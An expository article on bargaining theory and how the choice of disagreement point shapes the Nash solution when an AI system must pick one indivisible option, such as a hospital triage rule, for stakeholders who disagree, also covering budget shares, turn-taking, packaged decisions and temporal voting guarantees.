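# Choosing a fair default when an AI must pick one of a few options and its stakeholders disagree

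## The problem: one choice, several stakeholders and no agreement

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties with conflicting interests can settle on one outcome when they would all be better off agreeing than not. Nash (1950) gave the theory its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem*. His examples include trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union. AI researchers have since used the theory to study what an AI system should do when the people it serves want different things and it can do only one of them.

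The theory's answer depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. That outcome, or the list of the parties' utilities from it, is called the disagreement point, or default. When the choice is among a few options that nobody can split or mix, there may be no obvious default.

### One rule for every patient

Suppose a health service puts an AI triage system in charge of ordering its waiting list. The system has to rank any patient against any other, so it needs a single priority rule for all patients. Two groups of patients disagree about which rule to use. The first wants rule A, which favours the patients likely to gain most from treatment. The second wants rule B, which favours the sickest. Rule C also favours the sickest but moves down patients whom treatment can hardly help. It is neither group's favourite, but both value it fairly highly. Under present practice, Q, the staff on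 duty decide, and they lean towards the first group's view.

The two groups are the stakeholders, the people whose preferences the choice should respect. The rules are the options. The system cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose, because patients will be treated in some order whatever it does.

| Option | Value to the first group | Value to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, the first group's favourite | 10 | 0 |
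| B, the second group's favourite | 0 | 10 |
| C, a compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Q, present practice | 4 | 1 |
| W, a weaker compromise that replaces C in some variants | 4 | 4 |

The example and all its numbers are invented.

### What the numbers compare

Each number is a utility, a measure of how much a stakeholder values an outcome. The scale is based on stakeholders' choices between lotteries, which select an option at random with stated probabilities. The first group's 6 for rule C means it is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The second group values present practice so little that it would swap it for a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of B and a 90 per cent chance of A.

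A scale like this supports comparisons only within a group, because the zero and the unit of each group's scale are arbitrary. For the first group, the step from B up to C (6 points) matters more than the step from C up to A (4 points), but neither step can be compared with the second group's. Nash notes that if a function u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. Multiplying the first group's column by ten therefore leaves its preferences unchanged, but it changes which option has the higher total. With the original numbers C beats A by 12 to 10, and after the change C loses by 66 to 100. Anyone who wants to add up utilities has to judge how much one group's unit is worth in terms of the other's, and the table does not contain that judgement.

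Getting the judgement wrong also has consequences in real data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) examines a single model that predicts income from age for both white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The possible improvement over a baseline that predicts the same average for everyone was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. One standard method, which compares the two groups' shortfalls in absolute units, achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but left white workers worse off than under the baseline, by 74 per cent of their own possible improvement.

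### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every list of utilities that the parties can reach by agreeing. The disagreement point is the list of utilities they get if they don't agree. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

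In the triage case, the feasible set starts as four separate points, A, B, C and Q. Nash assumed a convex feasible set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Allowing lotteries between options adds the points on those lines. For example, a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each group, so it adds the point (5, 5). *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) keeps convexity as a condition of both Nash's solution and its best-known rival. The assumption may not hold in practice, since a health service may be unwilling to pick its triage rule by coin toss.

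The Nash bargaining solution looks at the feasible points that leave nobody below the default and selects the one with the largest product of gains. For two stakeholders with utilities u₁ and u₂ and default utilities d₁ and d₂, it maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

If the default is (0, 0), A scores 10 × 0 = 0, B scores 0 × 10 = 0, present practice scores 4 × 1 = 4, and C scores 6 × 6 = 36. C also scores higher than every other lottery over the four options, including the coin toss between A and B, which scores 25.

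A weighted version lets some stakeholders count for more. It maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Equal weights produce the ordinary solution. Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power, but a health service might set them by the size of each group. With the default at (0, 0) and lotteries allowed, C stays the solution as long as each group's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, a lottery between C and the favourite of the group with more weight does better.

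Weights also prevent a party from gaining influence by being counted as two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that replacing one party with two identical copies changes nothing if the copies share its weight. In the unweighted product, registering the first group as two would count its gain twice.

Nash started from four conditions, or axioms, and proved that for two parties only the product rule satisfies all of them.

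- Pareto optimality: no feasible alternative would make one party better off and the other no worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of anyone's utility scale makes no difference to which outcome wins.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some losing options drop out and the default stays put, the winner still wins.

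The proof is short enough to work through with the triage numbers. Scale invariance lets us divide both columns by 6, which moves C to (1, 1), A to (1.67, 0) and B to (0, 1.67). No option or lottery now has a total utility above 2, so they all fit within a larger problem that contains every pair of non-negative utilities with a total of 2 or less. This larger problem is the same for both sides, so symmetry requires equal utilities, and Pareto optimality then requires the best equal pair, (1, 1). C gives that pair and is one of the real options, so by the fourth axiom it remains the solution when the choice is limited to the real options and their lotteries.

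Without the symmetry axiom, the other three lead to the weighted versions. Theorists dispute the independence axiom most. Kıbrıs traces the main rival solution, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, to doubts about whether the options that drop out were irrelevant.

The Nash solution avoids the problem with totals because it satisfies the axiom of scale invariance. Multiplying the first group's column by ten raises C's score to 360 but leaves A's at 0, so C still ranks above A.

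### Two ways the default shapes the result

The default is an input that none of the four axioms determines. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two ways it affects the outcome.

The default rules out any agreement that leaves some party below it, however good that agreement is for the others. If failure to agree meant carrying on with present practice, which the first group values at 4, that group would never accept rule B. A method that only maximises the sum of utilities has no such floor. Baumann (2022) explains in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that this is why theorists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution.

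The default also strengthens whoever has little to lose from disagreement. Suppose a breakdown is worth −100 to the first group and 0 to the second. Rule B then brings the first group a gain of 100 and the second a gain of 10, a product of 1,000. The product for the compromise C is only 106 × 6 = 636, and A scores 0 because it gives the second group nothing over the default. The second group now gets its favourite, B, even though neither group has changed its mind about any of the rules. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this effect can override the weights. Under some defaults, a party with a weight of 1 per cent can decide the outcome alone.

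### When nobody can walk away

In some negotiations, the default is a fact about what happens without an agreement. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union that must agree on the tariff it will charge on European imports in the meantime. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the accession process ends. Both sides know this, and either can make it happen. A researcher who wants to predict the result of the talks can find out how much each side would mind that outcome.

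An AI designer usually wants bargaining theory to provide a standard of fairness rather than a prediction. According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can either describe what negotiators will do or prescribe an outcome to them, much as an arbitrator would. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, accepts only the descriptive use. In his view the Nash solution has "no merit as an ethical concept", because ethical decisions require comparisons of utility between people and Nash's axioms exclude them. He treats the solution as a forecast of what self-interested bargainers would agree on under ideal conditions, regardless of whether anyone likes it.

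This is a serious objection to using the formula for triage. If the second group gets its way because a breakdown in talks would hurt the first group more, the formula may correctly predict how the talks would end, but that is a poor reason to rank patients by one rule rather than another.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach under idealised conditions. They offer the Nash product, which multiplies together everyone's gains over a "non-cooperative baseline", as one way to measure how good an agreement is. They think it is sometimes right to bring real people together to bargain, but that this is more often too slow or too expensive, so the system has to simulate the negotiation or use rules that stand in for it.

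That project could still succeed despite Binmore's objection. But if the formula contains no ethics of its own, any fairness in the result must come from the designer's choices about whose preferences count, how much weight each gets, and which default to start from.

In a simulated bargain, the default is especially hard to define because no one can actually walk out. The two groups of patients never meet to negotiate. If they "failed to agree", the staff might carry on as before, the service might switch the system off, or a manager might impose a rule, and imagining a negotiation doesn't settle which. Han and colleagues face the same problem with their income predictor, and they handle it by having the designer pick a simple baseline model as the disagreement point. Their method then guarantees that no group ends up worse off than under that baseline, provided the baseline is one of the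 available models, but this protects a group very little if the baseline already serves it badly.

A default can be harder to find when the options are indivisible. Without Q, none of A, B and C is worse for both groups than another, so none of them could serve as a default that both groups would be glad to leave. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023), which covers optimisation problems with whole-number variables, has this problem and uses an artificial "dystopia point" in place of such a default. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns cooperation between agents too far apart to negotiate, describes two more principled approaches. One is to set axioms that a default should satisfy, and the other is to model the disagreement as a separate game and take the default from its equilibrium.

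Besides groups of patients, the stakeholders may be users of a shared assistant, institutions with different mandates, or citizens affected by a public decision. Levine and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies, and public health bodies that negotiate over how much weight each person's welfare should get when resources are scarce. But according to *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), AI methods that aim to represent many viewpoints at once usually don't include formal bargaining between the groups in conflict.

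In the philosophical literature, the parties to the bargain may be moral theories instead of people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, and weight each theory by that person's credence in it, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. One of their cases is close to the triage problem. Each of two theories has a favourite option worth 1 to it and 0 to the other theory, and a third option is worth 0.7 to both. With the default at (0, 0), the Nash solution selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

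Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between moral theories is a metaphor, and that no empirical fact obviously settles what would happen without agreement. They therefore treat the default as something to choose, and judge each candidate by whether the resulting bargaining theory gives sensible advice. The candidates they consider include the worst available utility for each party, a lottery over the parties' favourites, and a point fixed from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing. They tentatively prefer averaging an option's value across the theories instead of bargaining.

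## Why divisible resources have an obvious default, and what can be divided when the options cannot

Suppose the health service also has £10 million to spend on improvements, and the two groups of patients want different ones. If they fail to agree, the obvious fallback is to give each group £5 million to spend as it likes. If one group has three times as many patients as the other, the service might prefer shares of £7.5 million and £2.5 million. Either division can serve as the default for a bargain, because each group knows what its share would buy, can spend it without the other's permission, and can turn down any joint plan it values less than its share.

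When the options cannot be divided, as with priority rules, a decision-maker can sometimes divide something else, such as time or money. This avoids the harder problem of finding a default for an indivisible choice.

### Shares of a budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, build a theory of moral uncertainty on this kind of default. Their main example is Jane, who plans to give away her fortune but can't decide between two moral theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and the other that she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that each theory has a representative, who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in that theory. If she has 60 per cent credence in the theory that favours deworming, the default is to spend 60 per cent of the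 money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens. The representatives can agree on a different plan, but only if both prefer it to the default. Here neither can offer the other anything, so Jane splits her money 60/40.

Another of their examples leaves room for a deal. Jane now has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more happy people and a theory on which creating people is wrong. One representative would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and if each spends half the money the two programmes cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets below their own favourite programme but above achieving nothing. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the values to the two theories are

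10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

At the default, f and c are both 0.5 and both values are 0. Spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 under each theory. The Nash product is then 9, the largest possible for any division of the money. The default achieves nothing here, but it still works as one because each representative knows what she would get by refusing the deal.

Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that proportional shares give no guidance when the options are discrete. They illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man called George into its path. A person with 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing him can't push him by one tenth. Adding an intermediate option doesn't help. Dangling George's legs over the track might save one of the strangers, but a theory that forbids using George in this way would forbid that too.

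A divisible resource may have indivisible effects. In another of their cases, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is only time to block one shaft fully with bricks. Two moral theories differ on which animals to save. Splitting the bricks equally between the shafts would kill all the animals, which is the worst outcome under both theories.

For discrete choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace each party's share with a chance, equal to its weight, of winning a lottery to decide alone. In another version they offer, the parties bargain as if the lottery will take place, but the decision-maker then adopts the option with the highest probability.

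### Why a share differs from a chance

Half of a budget and an even chance of the whole budget deliver the same money on average, but they can be worth different amounts to the group that gets them. Suppose the whole budget is worth 1 to a group and no budget is worth 0. The value of a half share then depends on how the group's utility rises with the fraction x it receives.

| Utility of a fraction x | Half share for certain | Coin toss for everything |
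|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √x (the first pounds matter most) | about 0.71 | 0.5 |
| x² (the last pounds matter most) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The square root suits a group that would buy the most useful things first, because half the money then achieves well over half the good. The square suits a group that wants something expensive, such as a scanner, and can do little with half the price. Dividing the money is therefore an attractive default for groups of the first kind, but two groups that each want a scanner might both prefer the toss.

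Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the linear case to criticise the Nash solution. James has a fixed sum to give away and can't decide between a theory on which he should fight poverty and one on which he should help animals. Suppose he has equal credence in both and gives a fraction λ of the money to poverty relief. If this is worth λ on the first theory and 1 − λ on the second, and the default is (0, 0), the Nash product is λ(1 − λ), which is largest when he splits the money equally. But a coin toss for the whole sum also has an expected value of 0.5 on each theory, so its Nash product is the same and the Nash solution ranks it equal to the split.

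Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. They suggest that either the utilities in such cases aren't linear, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause, however natural it feels. They also consider the defence that if many donors in James's position each tossed a coin, the total would be divided between the causes anyway. They would rather first settle what someone unsure about morality should do, and only later consider which procedures work well when many people follow them.

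The tie matters less if the split is the default, as Kaczmarek and colleagues propose. Neither representative has a reason to leave the default, because neither gains by swapping a guaranteed half for a 50% chance of the whole.

Shares also limit what each party can do to the others. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier and less formal account of the same approach, Plant (2022) considers someone with 10 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have, and the rest in common-sense views that don't require this. With proportional shares, the demanding view controls a tenth of the person's resources, so they give away roughly 10 per cent. A lottery would instead give that view a one-tenth chance of controlling everything.

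A priority rule always controls everything in this sense, because the rule the health service adopts applies to both groups' patients. Shares of money are safer, but they don't protect anyone completely. One party's spending can undo another's, as with the fertility and contraception programmes.

### A separate output for each user

When users of an AI assistant want different things from it, the developer can often give each user their own version. One can get short answers and another long ones, so they don't need to bargain.

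This works when each output is close to a private good, which has value only to the person who receives it. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, distinguish private goods from public decisions, which can benefit many people at once. They point out that envy makes little sense in a public decision. If Alice dislikes the restaurant Bob chose, swapping places with him won't help, because she would still eat the same food.

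Giving each user a separate output doesn't turn a public decision into a private one when people have a stake in what others receive. An assistant that coaches one patient to describe symptoms in a way that moves him up the waiting list harms everyone he overtakes. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) examines such cases, in which people care about who gets the other items as well as their own, and points out that public decision-making is the more general problem and includes these cases.

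The health service could try to separate the groups by reserving half its appointments for a list ranked by rule A and half for a list ranked by rule B. Two patients with the same illness and prospects might then wait different lengths of time because they were on different lists, so a service that has to treat like cases alike can't split its appointments this way.

### Compensation in money

Money can sometimes be divided when the decision can't. In the variant of the triage example where the best compromise is W, worth 4 to each group, suppose each group values £1 million at one point on its own scale. The service could adopt rule A and have the first group pay the second £5 million. The first group would end up with 10 − 5 = 5 and the second with 0 + 5 = 5, so both would do better than under W.

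Compensation works only if the party that gets its way can afford to pay and the other party accepts money as making up for its loss. Patients waiting for treatment rarely have a common fund, and many people would object to buying priority in a queue for medical care. A payment may also never reach the people who lose most, since some may die while waiting.

A group's wealth also affects how much compensation it needs. If the second group is poor, £1 million might be worth three points to it, and about £1.7 million would compensate it for losing five points. The service could then satisfy everyone at lower cost by always deciding against the poorer group.

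Compensation in other forms has a similar limit, because each side must have something the other wants. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a man choosing between a new car and a donation to a malaria charity. The representative of a demanding moral theory badly wants him to donate everything. The representative of common-sense morality considers both choices permissible, so there is nothing she wants in return. She has no reason either to sign a contract or to refuse one.

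### Taking turns

The health service could use rule A in odd years and rule B in even years. Each group would get 10 in one year and 0 in the next, an average of 5. A coin toss between the rules has the same expected value, but taking turns guarantees each group its favourite rule half the time. Both groups would also do better than under W every year, which is worth 4 to each.

They would do worse than under C, which is worth 6 every year. Conitzer and colleagues give a general version of this problem. Two players face two decisions. In each, an extreme option is worth 1 to one player and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 2/3 to both. If the players take turns, they choose the extremes, because the player who is deciding has no reason to choose a compromise. Each then gets 1 in total, while two compromises would give each 4/3.

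Taking turns also works only if there will be a later decision. Plant observes that in a one-off dispute the stronger party could impose its choice. If the parties expect to meet again, the stronger one has a reason to hold back, because the weaker one can later refuse to cooperate on something the stronger one cares about. The parties cannot take turns on a decision that nobody can reverse, such as closing a hospital and selling the land.

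Taking turns is also fair only if the people who lose the first turn are still around for the next. Some of the patients who would have been treated sooner under rule B will have died before the service switches to it, so they won't benefit from their group's turn.

Finally, taking strict turns doesn't account for how much each person cares about each choice. In one of Plant's examples, two friends want to have dinner together. One will eat only at vegan restaurants, and the other slightly prefers steakhouses. Alternating between the two would work badly, since the vegan wouldn't come to the steakhouse. A more natural deal is that they always eat at vegan restaurants and the other friend chooses the bar when they go for drinks.

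### Packages of decisions

Deals of this kind combine several decisions. Conitzer and colleagues describe Alice, who likes Italian food, and Bob, who likes Indian food. If dinner is the only decision, one of them may have to give way. If they are also going to see a film, Bob might accept an Italian dinner in exchange for choosing the film.

In a numerical example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. According to the utilitarian theory, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. According to common-sense morality, killing one person is much worse than letting two die, and helping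 the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The table shows the combined utilities, with the utilitarian theory first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

For each theory, the decision it treats as minor makes a difference of 1 point and the decision it treats as major makes a difference of 19.

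Suppose Jenny bargains over each decision separately, and in each the theories disagree about which of two options is better. If she has equal credence in the theories and the default gives each theory its worst available utility, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. Because the solution is scale invariant, a decision worth 1 point gets the same coin toss as a decision worth 19. After two separate tosses, all four combinations of options are equally likely, and each theory's expected utility is 0.

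If she bargains over both decisions together and the default is again the worst utility for each theory, (−10, −10), then letting two die and reducing extinction risk is worth (9, 9). That is a gain of 19 for each theory, with a product of 361. The combination worth (−9, −9) has a product of 1, and the remaining two have a product of 0. No lottery does better than (9, 9). This outcome follows each theory's preference on the decision that matters more under that theory.

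This is a large improvement, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the difference between the two results as an objection to bargaining. They call the separate decisions a "small-world" model and the package a "grand-world" model. In principle the best model is the largest, one covering everything Jenny will ever decide, but nobody can work with a model of that size. Any smaller grouping seems arbitrary, and a recommendation that depends on the grouping is then arbitrary too.

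Averaging the utilities across the theories avoids this problem as long as the decisions are independent. The total for a package is then the sum of the totals for its parts, so the best package consists of the best choice on each decision. In Jenny's case, averaging selects (9, 9) whether or not she combines the decisions. But averaging requires a common unit for the two theories' utilities. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gave the grouping problem as one of their reasons for tentatively preferring averaging. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder conclusion from the version published in 2024, that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than averaging.

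Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled way to group decisions, which is to treat everything the decision-maker is able to decide on now as one choice. Jenny can easily consider all four combinations at once, so she should bargain over the package. No ordinary person can settle on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the package needn't grow without limit. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what exactly counts as being able to decide.

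Their reply explains why Jenny should combine her two decisions, but it makes the answer depend on how many decisions the planner can consider at once. A planner who could consider more would bargain over a larger package, and might reach a different result from the same preferences. In an organisation, the answer would also depend on who has authority over which decisions. A health service might be able to combine its triage rule with its clinic opening hours, but not with a decision that belongs to another public body.

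Part of the difficulty goes away if the parties use the result of separate bargaining as the default for the package. No party can then lose by combining decisions, since it can insist on what it would have got separately. In Jenny's case that default is (0, 0), and (9, 9) still wins, with a product of 81. The decision-maker still has to choose how many decisions to combine, and different packages may divide the gains differently.

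Although packages of decisions achieve little when everyone cares most about the same decision, they may be the only sensible way to divide something. Plant imagines a student who is unsure between two moral theories, one that puts AI safety first and one that puts global poverty first, and who must choose a career and decide where to donate. Splitting the career 60 to 40 would probably lead to failure in both fields. Specialising in one field and giving more money to the other could satisfy both theories better.

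### Fairness guarantees for a series of decisions

Conitzer and colleagues ask what each person can fairly demand from a set of public decisions. They start with the proportional share, which for n people is 1/n of the total utility a person would get by making every decision herself. For the single choice of a triage rule, each group would get 10 by deciding alone, so its proportional share is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Rule C gives both groups at least their share because each values it at 6. If only A, B and W are available, no rule does.

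Since nobody can guarantee the proportional share in every case, Conitzer and colleagues define weaker standards that someone can meet.

One is the round robin share. It is what a person could count on if people took turns making decisions, she went last, and everyone else's choices were worth nothing to her. Suppose the health service chooses between A and B in each of four years. Each group is sure to control two years, so its round robin share is 20. With n people, a person's share is the sum of every nth value when the decisions are ranked from most to least valuable to her.

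Another standard is proportionality up to one issue. An outcome meets it if each person has her proportional share or would have it if one decision were changed to her favourite option.

Conitzer and colleagues compare taking turns with two other ways of choosing an outcome. One, the leximin rule, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. The other maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

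| Method | Pareto optimal? | Round robin share | Proportional up to one issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | No | Always | Always |
| Leximin, after rescaling everyone's utilities by their round robin share | Yes | Always | At least half the required level |
| Largest product of utilities | Yes | At least 1/n of it | Always |

None of the three has all the properties, and Conitzer and colleagues left open whether any method could. They also proved that finding a Pareto optimal outcome that gives everyone their round robin share is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large set of decisions.

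When there is only one decision, any option meets the weaker standards. With two groups, the group that goes last never gets a turn, so its round robin share is 0. Any outcome is also proportional up to one issue, because changing the only decision would give the losing group everything it wants. The health service could therefore pick A and meet both standards, even though the second group gets 0.

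The definitions also assume that no option has a negative value for anyone. If options can be harmful, a person's best possible total may be 0, and changing one decision may not be enough to reach it. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* proposes a different fair share for these cases.

Research on voting over time provides guarantees for groups rather than individuals. In 2020, Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting, a framework in which each result can depend on earlier rounds. In *Online Temporal Voting*, Borodin and Lueger (2026) write that his framework highlights the danger that a series of votes keeps ignoring the same people. In their example, friends vote each week on where to have dinner. A third of them always vote for pizza, and the rest hate pizza but can't agree on an alternative, so everyone eats pizza every week.

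Borodin and Lueger see uses for these methods in AI systems that have to merge the outputs of several language models over a sequence of decisions. They also see uses in "virtual democracy", where models of people's preferences vote on their behalf because there are too many decisions for people to vote on themselves.

A common guarantee in this field is proportional justified representation. Suppose a group makes up a fraction g of the voters, and in t rounds there is an option that all its members approve. There must then be at least t × g rounds, rounded down, in which the rule selects an option that at least one member approves. If a third of the voters agree in all of 12 rounds, they are entitled to four such rounds. The friends who hate pizza can't agree with one another, but each counts as a group of one, so in a party of nine each is entitled to one acceptable dinner in nine weeks.

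The rounding removes this protection when there are few rounds. With only one round, t × g is below 1 for every group that doesn't include everyone, so the entitlement is 0. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, notes that when there are fewer rounds than voters, such rules can ignore some individuals in every round. No rule can avoid this if all the voters approve different options, because each round can then satisfy only one of them.

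Teh also measures how much these guarantees reduce the total number of approvals. A weak guarantee, which entitles a large or united enough group to one success, barely reduces the total when there are far more rounds than voters. Under stronger guarantees, the best possible total can exceed the best total that satisfies the guarantee by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters, even if the number of rounds grows in line with the number of voters.

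People can also exploit a rule that compensates past losers. Borodin and Lueger describe free-riding, in which a voter withholds approval from an option that will win anyway, to appear neglected and gain influence later. They know of no rule that fully prevents this kind of manipulation and meets a substantial proportionality guarantee exactly. They do show that the Serial Dictator rule prevents manipulation and falls short of proportional justified representation by at most a constant number of rounds. That shortfall hardly matters over hundreds of decisions, but over three or four it could be everything a group is entitled to.

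Other recent papers extend the approach to new kinds of votes. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) covers votes on options that people would rather avoid. According to Teh, the usual notions of proportionality are not well defined for such options. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) covers voters who rank the options instead of approving some of them.

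### When a choice is truly indivisible

A choice resists all these methods if it is single, rare, binding on everyone and without an accepted currency.

A decision is single if there is no other decision to trade against it. Other decisions count only if the same decision-maker controls them and the stakeholders differ about which matters most. A decision is rare if it won't come up again often enough, or soon enough, for today's losers to get their choice later. It binds everyone if one person's output affects the rest, so that giving each person a separate output would still leave them affected by the others' outputs. It has no accepted currency if the losers would not consider money, or anything else the winners could offer, adequate compensation.

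Under fairly ordinary conditions, the choice of triage rule leaves the groups nothing to divide. This happens if the service will keep the rule for ten years, has no authority over anything else the groups could trade, must treat like cases alike, and cannot let patients pay for priority. Any bargain then needs a default from another source.

Some of those conditions can be changed by design. The service could review the rule every year, which would turn one decision into ten and let the groups take turns. Alternating between A and B is worth 5 a year to each group, which is an improvement if the best available compromise is W. If C is available, both groups would do better to adopt it and keep it.

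## Candidate defaults and how each changes the outcome

Even when there is nothing to divide, a designer can choose among several defaults. One is an outcome fixed from outside the bargain, such as present practice. The anti-utopia point is the set of worst results each stakeholder could get from any of the options. The random dictator default selects a stakeholder at random and adopts that stakeholder's favourite option. The threat point is the outcome if bargaining breaks down and each party does whatever most improves its bargaining position.

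The table applies them to the triage rules, with equal weights and lotteries allowed.

| Default | Value to the two groups | Nash solution | Value of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice, Q | (4, 1) | C with probability 5/6, A with probability 1/6 | about (6.67, 5) |
| Anti-utopia point | (0, 0) | C | (6, 6) |
| Random dictator | (5, 5) | C | (6, 6) |
| Threat point | depends on what each group could do to the other | varies | varies |

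Present practice gives a different answer because the Nash product depends on percentage changes in gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. On a logarithmic scale, going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. A group that would do fairly well without an agreement has only a small gain, so each extra point is a large percentage increase.

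Compared with present practice, C gives the first group 2 more points and the second group 5 more. Mixing in some chance of A takes 1.5 points from the second group for every point it gives the first. Starting from C, giving the first group one more point this way raises its gain by 50 per cent and cuts the second group's by 30 per cent. The trade stops being worthwhile when the two percentages are equal, which happens when the first group scores 6.67 and the second scores 5.

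With equal weights, C remains the solution as long as neither group's gain from it is more than one and a half times the other's. The defaults (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give the groups equal gains from C, so C is the solution whichever of them the service uses.

### Present practice and inaction

The health service can continue its present practice if the groups reject every proposal, and both groups know from experience what that practice is worth. Using it as the default also guarantees that neither group ends up worse off than it is today.

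That guarantee is worth more to the group that is doing better today. The staff lean towards the first group's view, so under this default the new rule also favors that group, even though A, B and C treat the groups symmetrically. The first group gets 6.67 instead of the 6 it would get from the compromise, and the second gets 5.

The bias is stronger when there are only two options and one is to do nothing. Suppose the only alternative to present practice is rule B. The first group prefers present practice by 4 to 0, and the second prefers B by 10 to 1. A lottery with probability p of adopting B is worth 4 − 4p to the first group, which is below its default of 4 for any p above 0. Present practice therefore wins whatever the weights, even if the second group has 99 per cent of the patients. If the service had adopted rule B a year earlier, B would be the default and would win for the same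 reason.

The same thing happens when the parties are moral theories. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in a theory that requires them to intervene in an emergency, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids it. If inaction is the default, they must not intervene, because intervening would be worse than the default according to the less probable theory.

It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. If the health service switches off its AI system, the staff might return to present practice, or they might treat patients in order of arrival. Suppose the two groups value order of arrival at (1, 4), the reverse of present practice. With order of arrival as the default, the Nash solution is C with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6, which favours the second group. A designer who calls either default "inaction" is therefore already favouring one of the groups.

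Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another default from outside the bargain, the option that would be best if moral considerations were set aside. For the health service, this might be the cheapest rule to run. That rule would be easy to identify, but its low cost gives the group that dislikes it no reason to accept a weaker bargaining position.

The status quo is easier to defend as a default if people have a right to what they already have. A patient with a confirmed date for an operation can reasonably object to a new rule that takes it away. The first group has no such claim to the staff's habit of favoring it. Whether present practice is a fair default therefore depends on how it came about and what people were promised, neither of which the utilities show.

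### The worst outcome for each stakeholder

The anti-utopia point consists of the lowest value in each stakeholder's column. In the triage example, the lowest value is 0 for both groups, from rule B for the first group and rule A for the second. The resulting point is (0, 0), though no option or lottery is worth 0 to both groups.

Setting the default at each stakeholder's worst utility among the options requires no information beyond the options and their utilities. It rules out no option in advance, because every option gives every stakeholder at least that much. It also doesn't favour any stakeholder for being better off today.

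For two opposed options, it implies that the Nash solution is the random dictator lottery (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1).

To prove it, suppose one party prefers option a and the other prefers option b. Let D₁ be the amount by which the first party prefers a to b, and D₂ the amount by which the second prefers b to a. At the anti-utopia point, each party has the utility of its less preferred option. A lottery that selects a with probability λ therefore gives the parties gains of λD₁ and (1 − λ)D₂. The weighted Nash product is

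(λD₁)^w₁ × ((1 − λ)D₂)^w₂ = (D₁^w₁ × D₂^w₂) × λ^w₁ × (1 − λ)^w₂.

The bracket on the right doesn't contain λ, so it has no effect on which lottery is best. The logarithm of the rest is

w₁ log λ + w₂ log(1 − λ),

and its slope is w₁/λ − w₂/(1 − λ). Since the weights add up to 1, the slope is positive when λ is below w₁, zero when λ equals w₁, and negative when λ is higher. The best lottery therefore selects a with probability w₁ and b with probability w₂, which is what a random dictator would do.

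With only two options, the amounts D₁ and D₂ drop out of the formula, so the result depends only on the weights. This is why Jenny's two separate decisions both resulted in a fair coin toss, although the stakes were so different.

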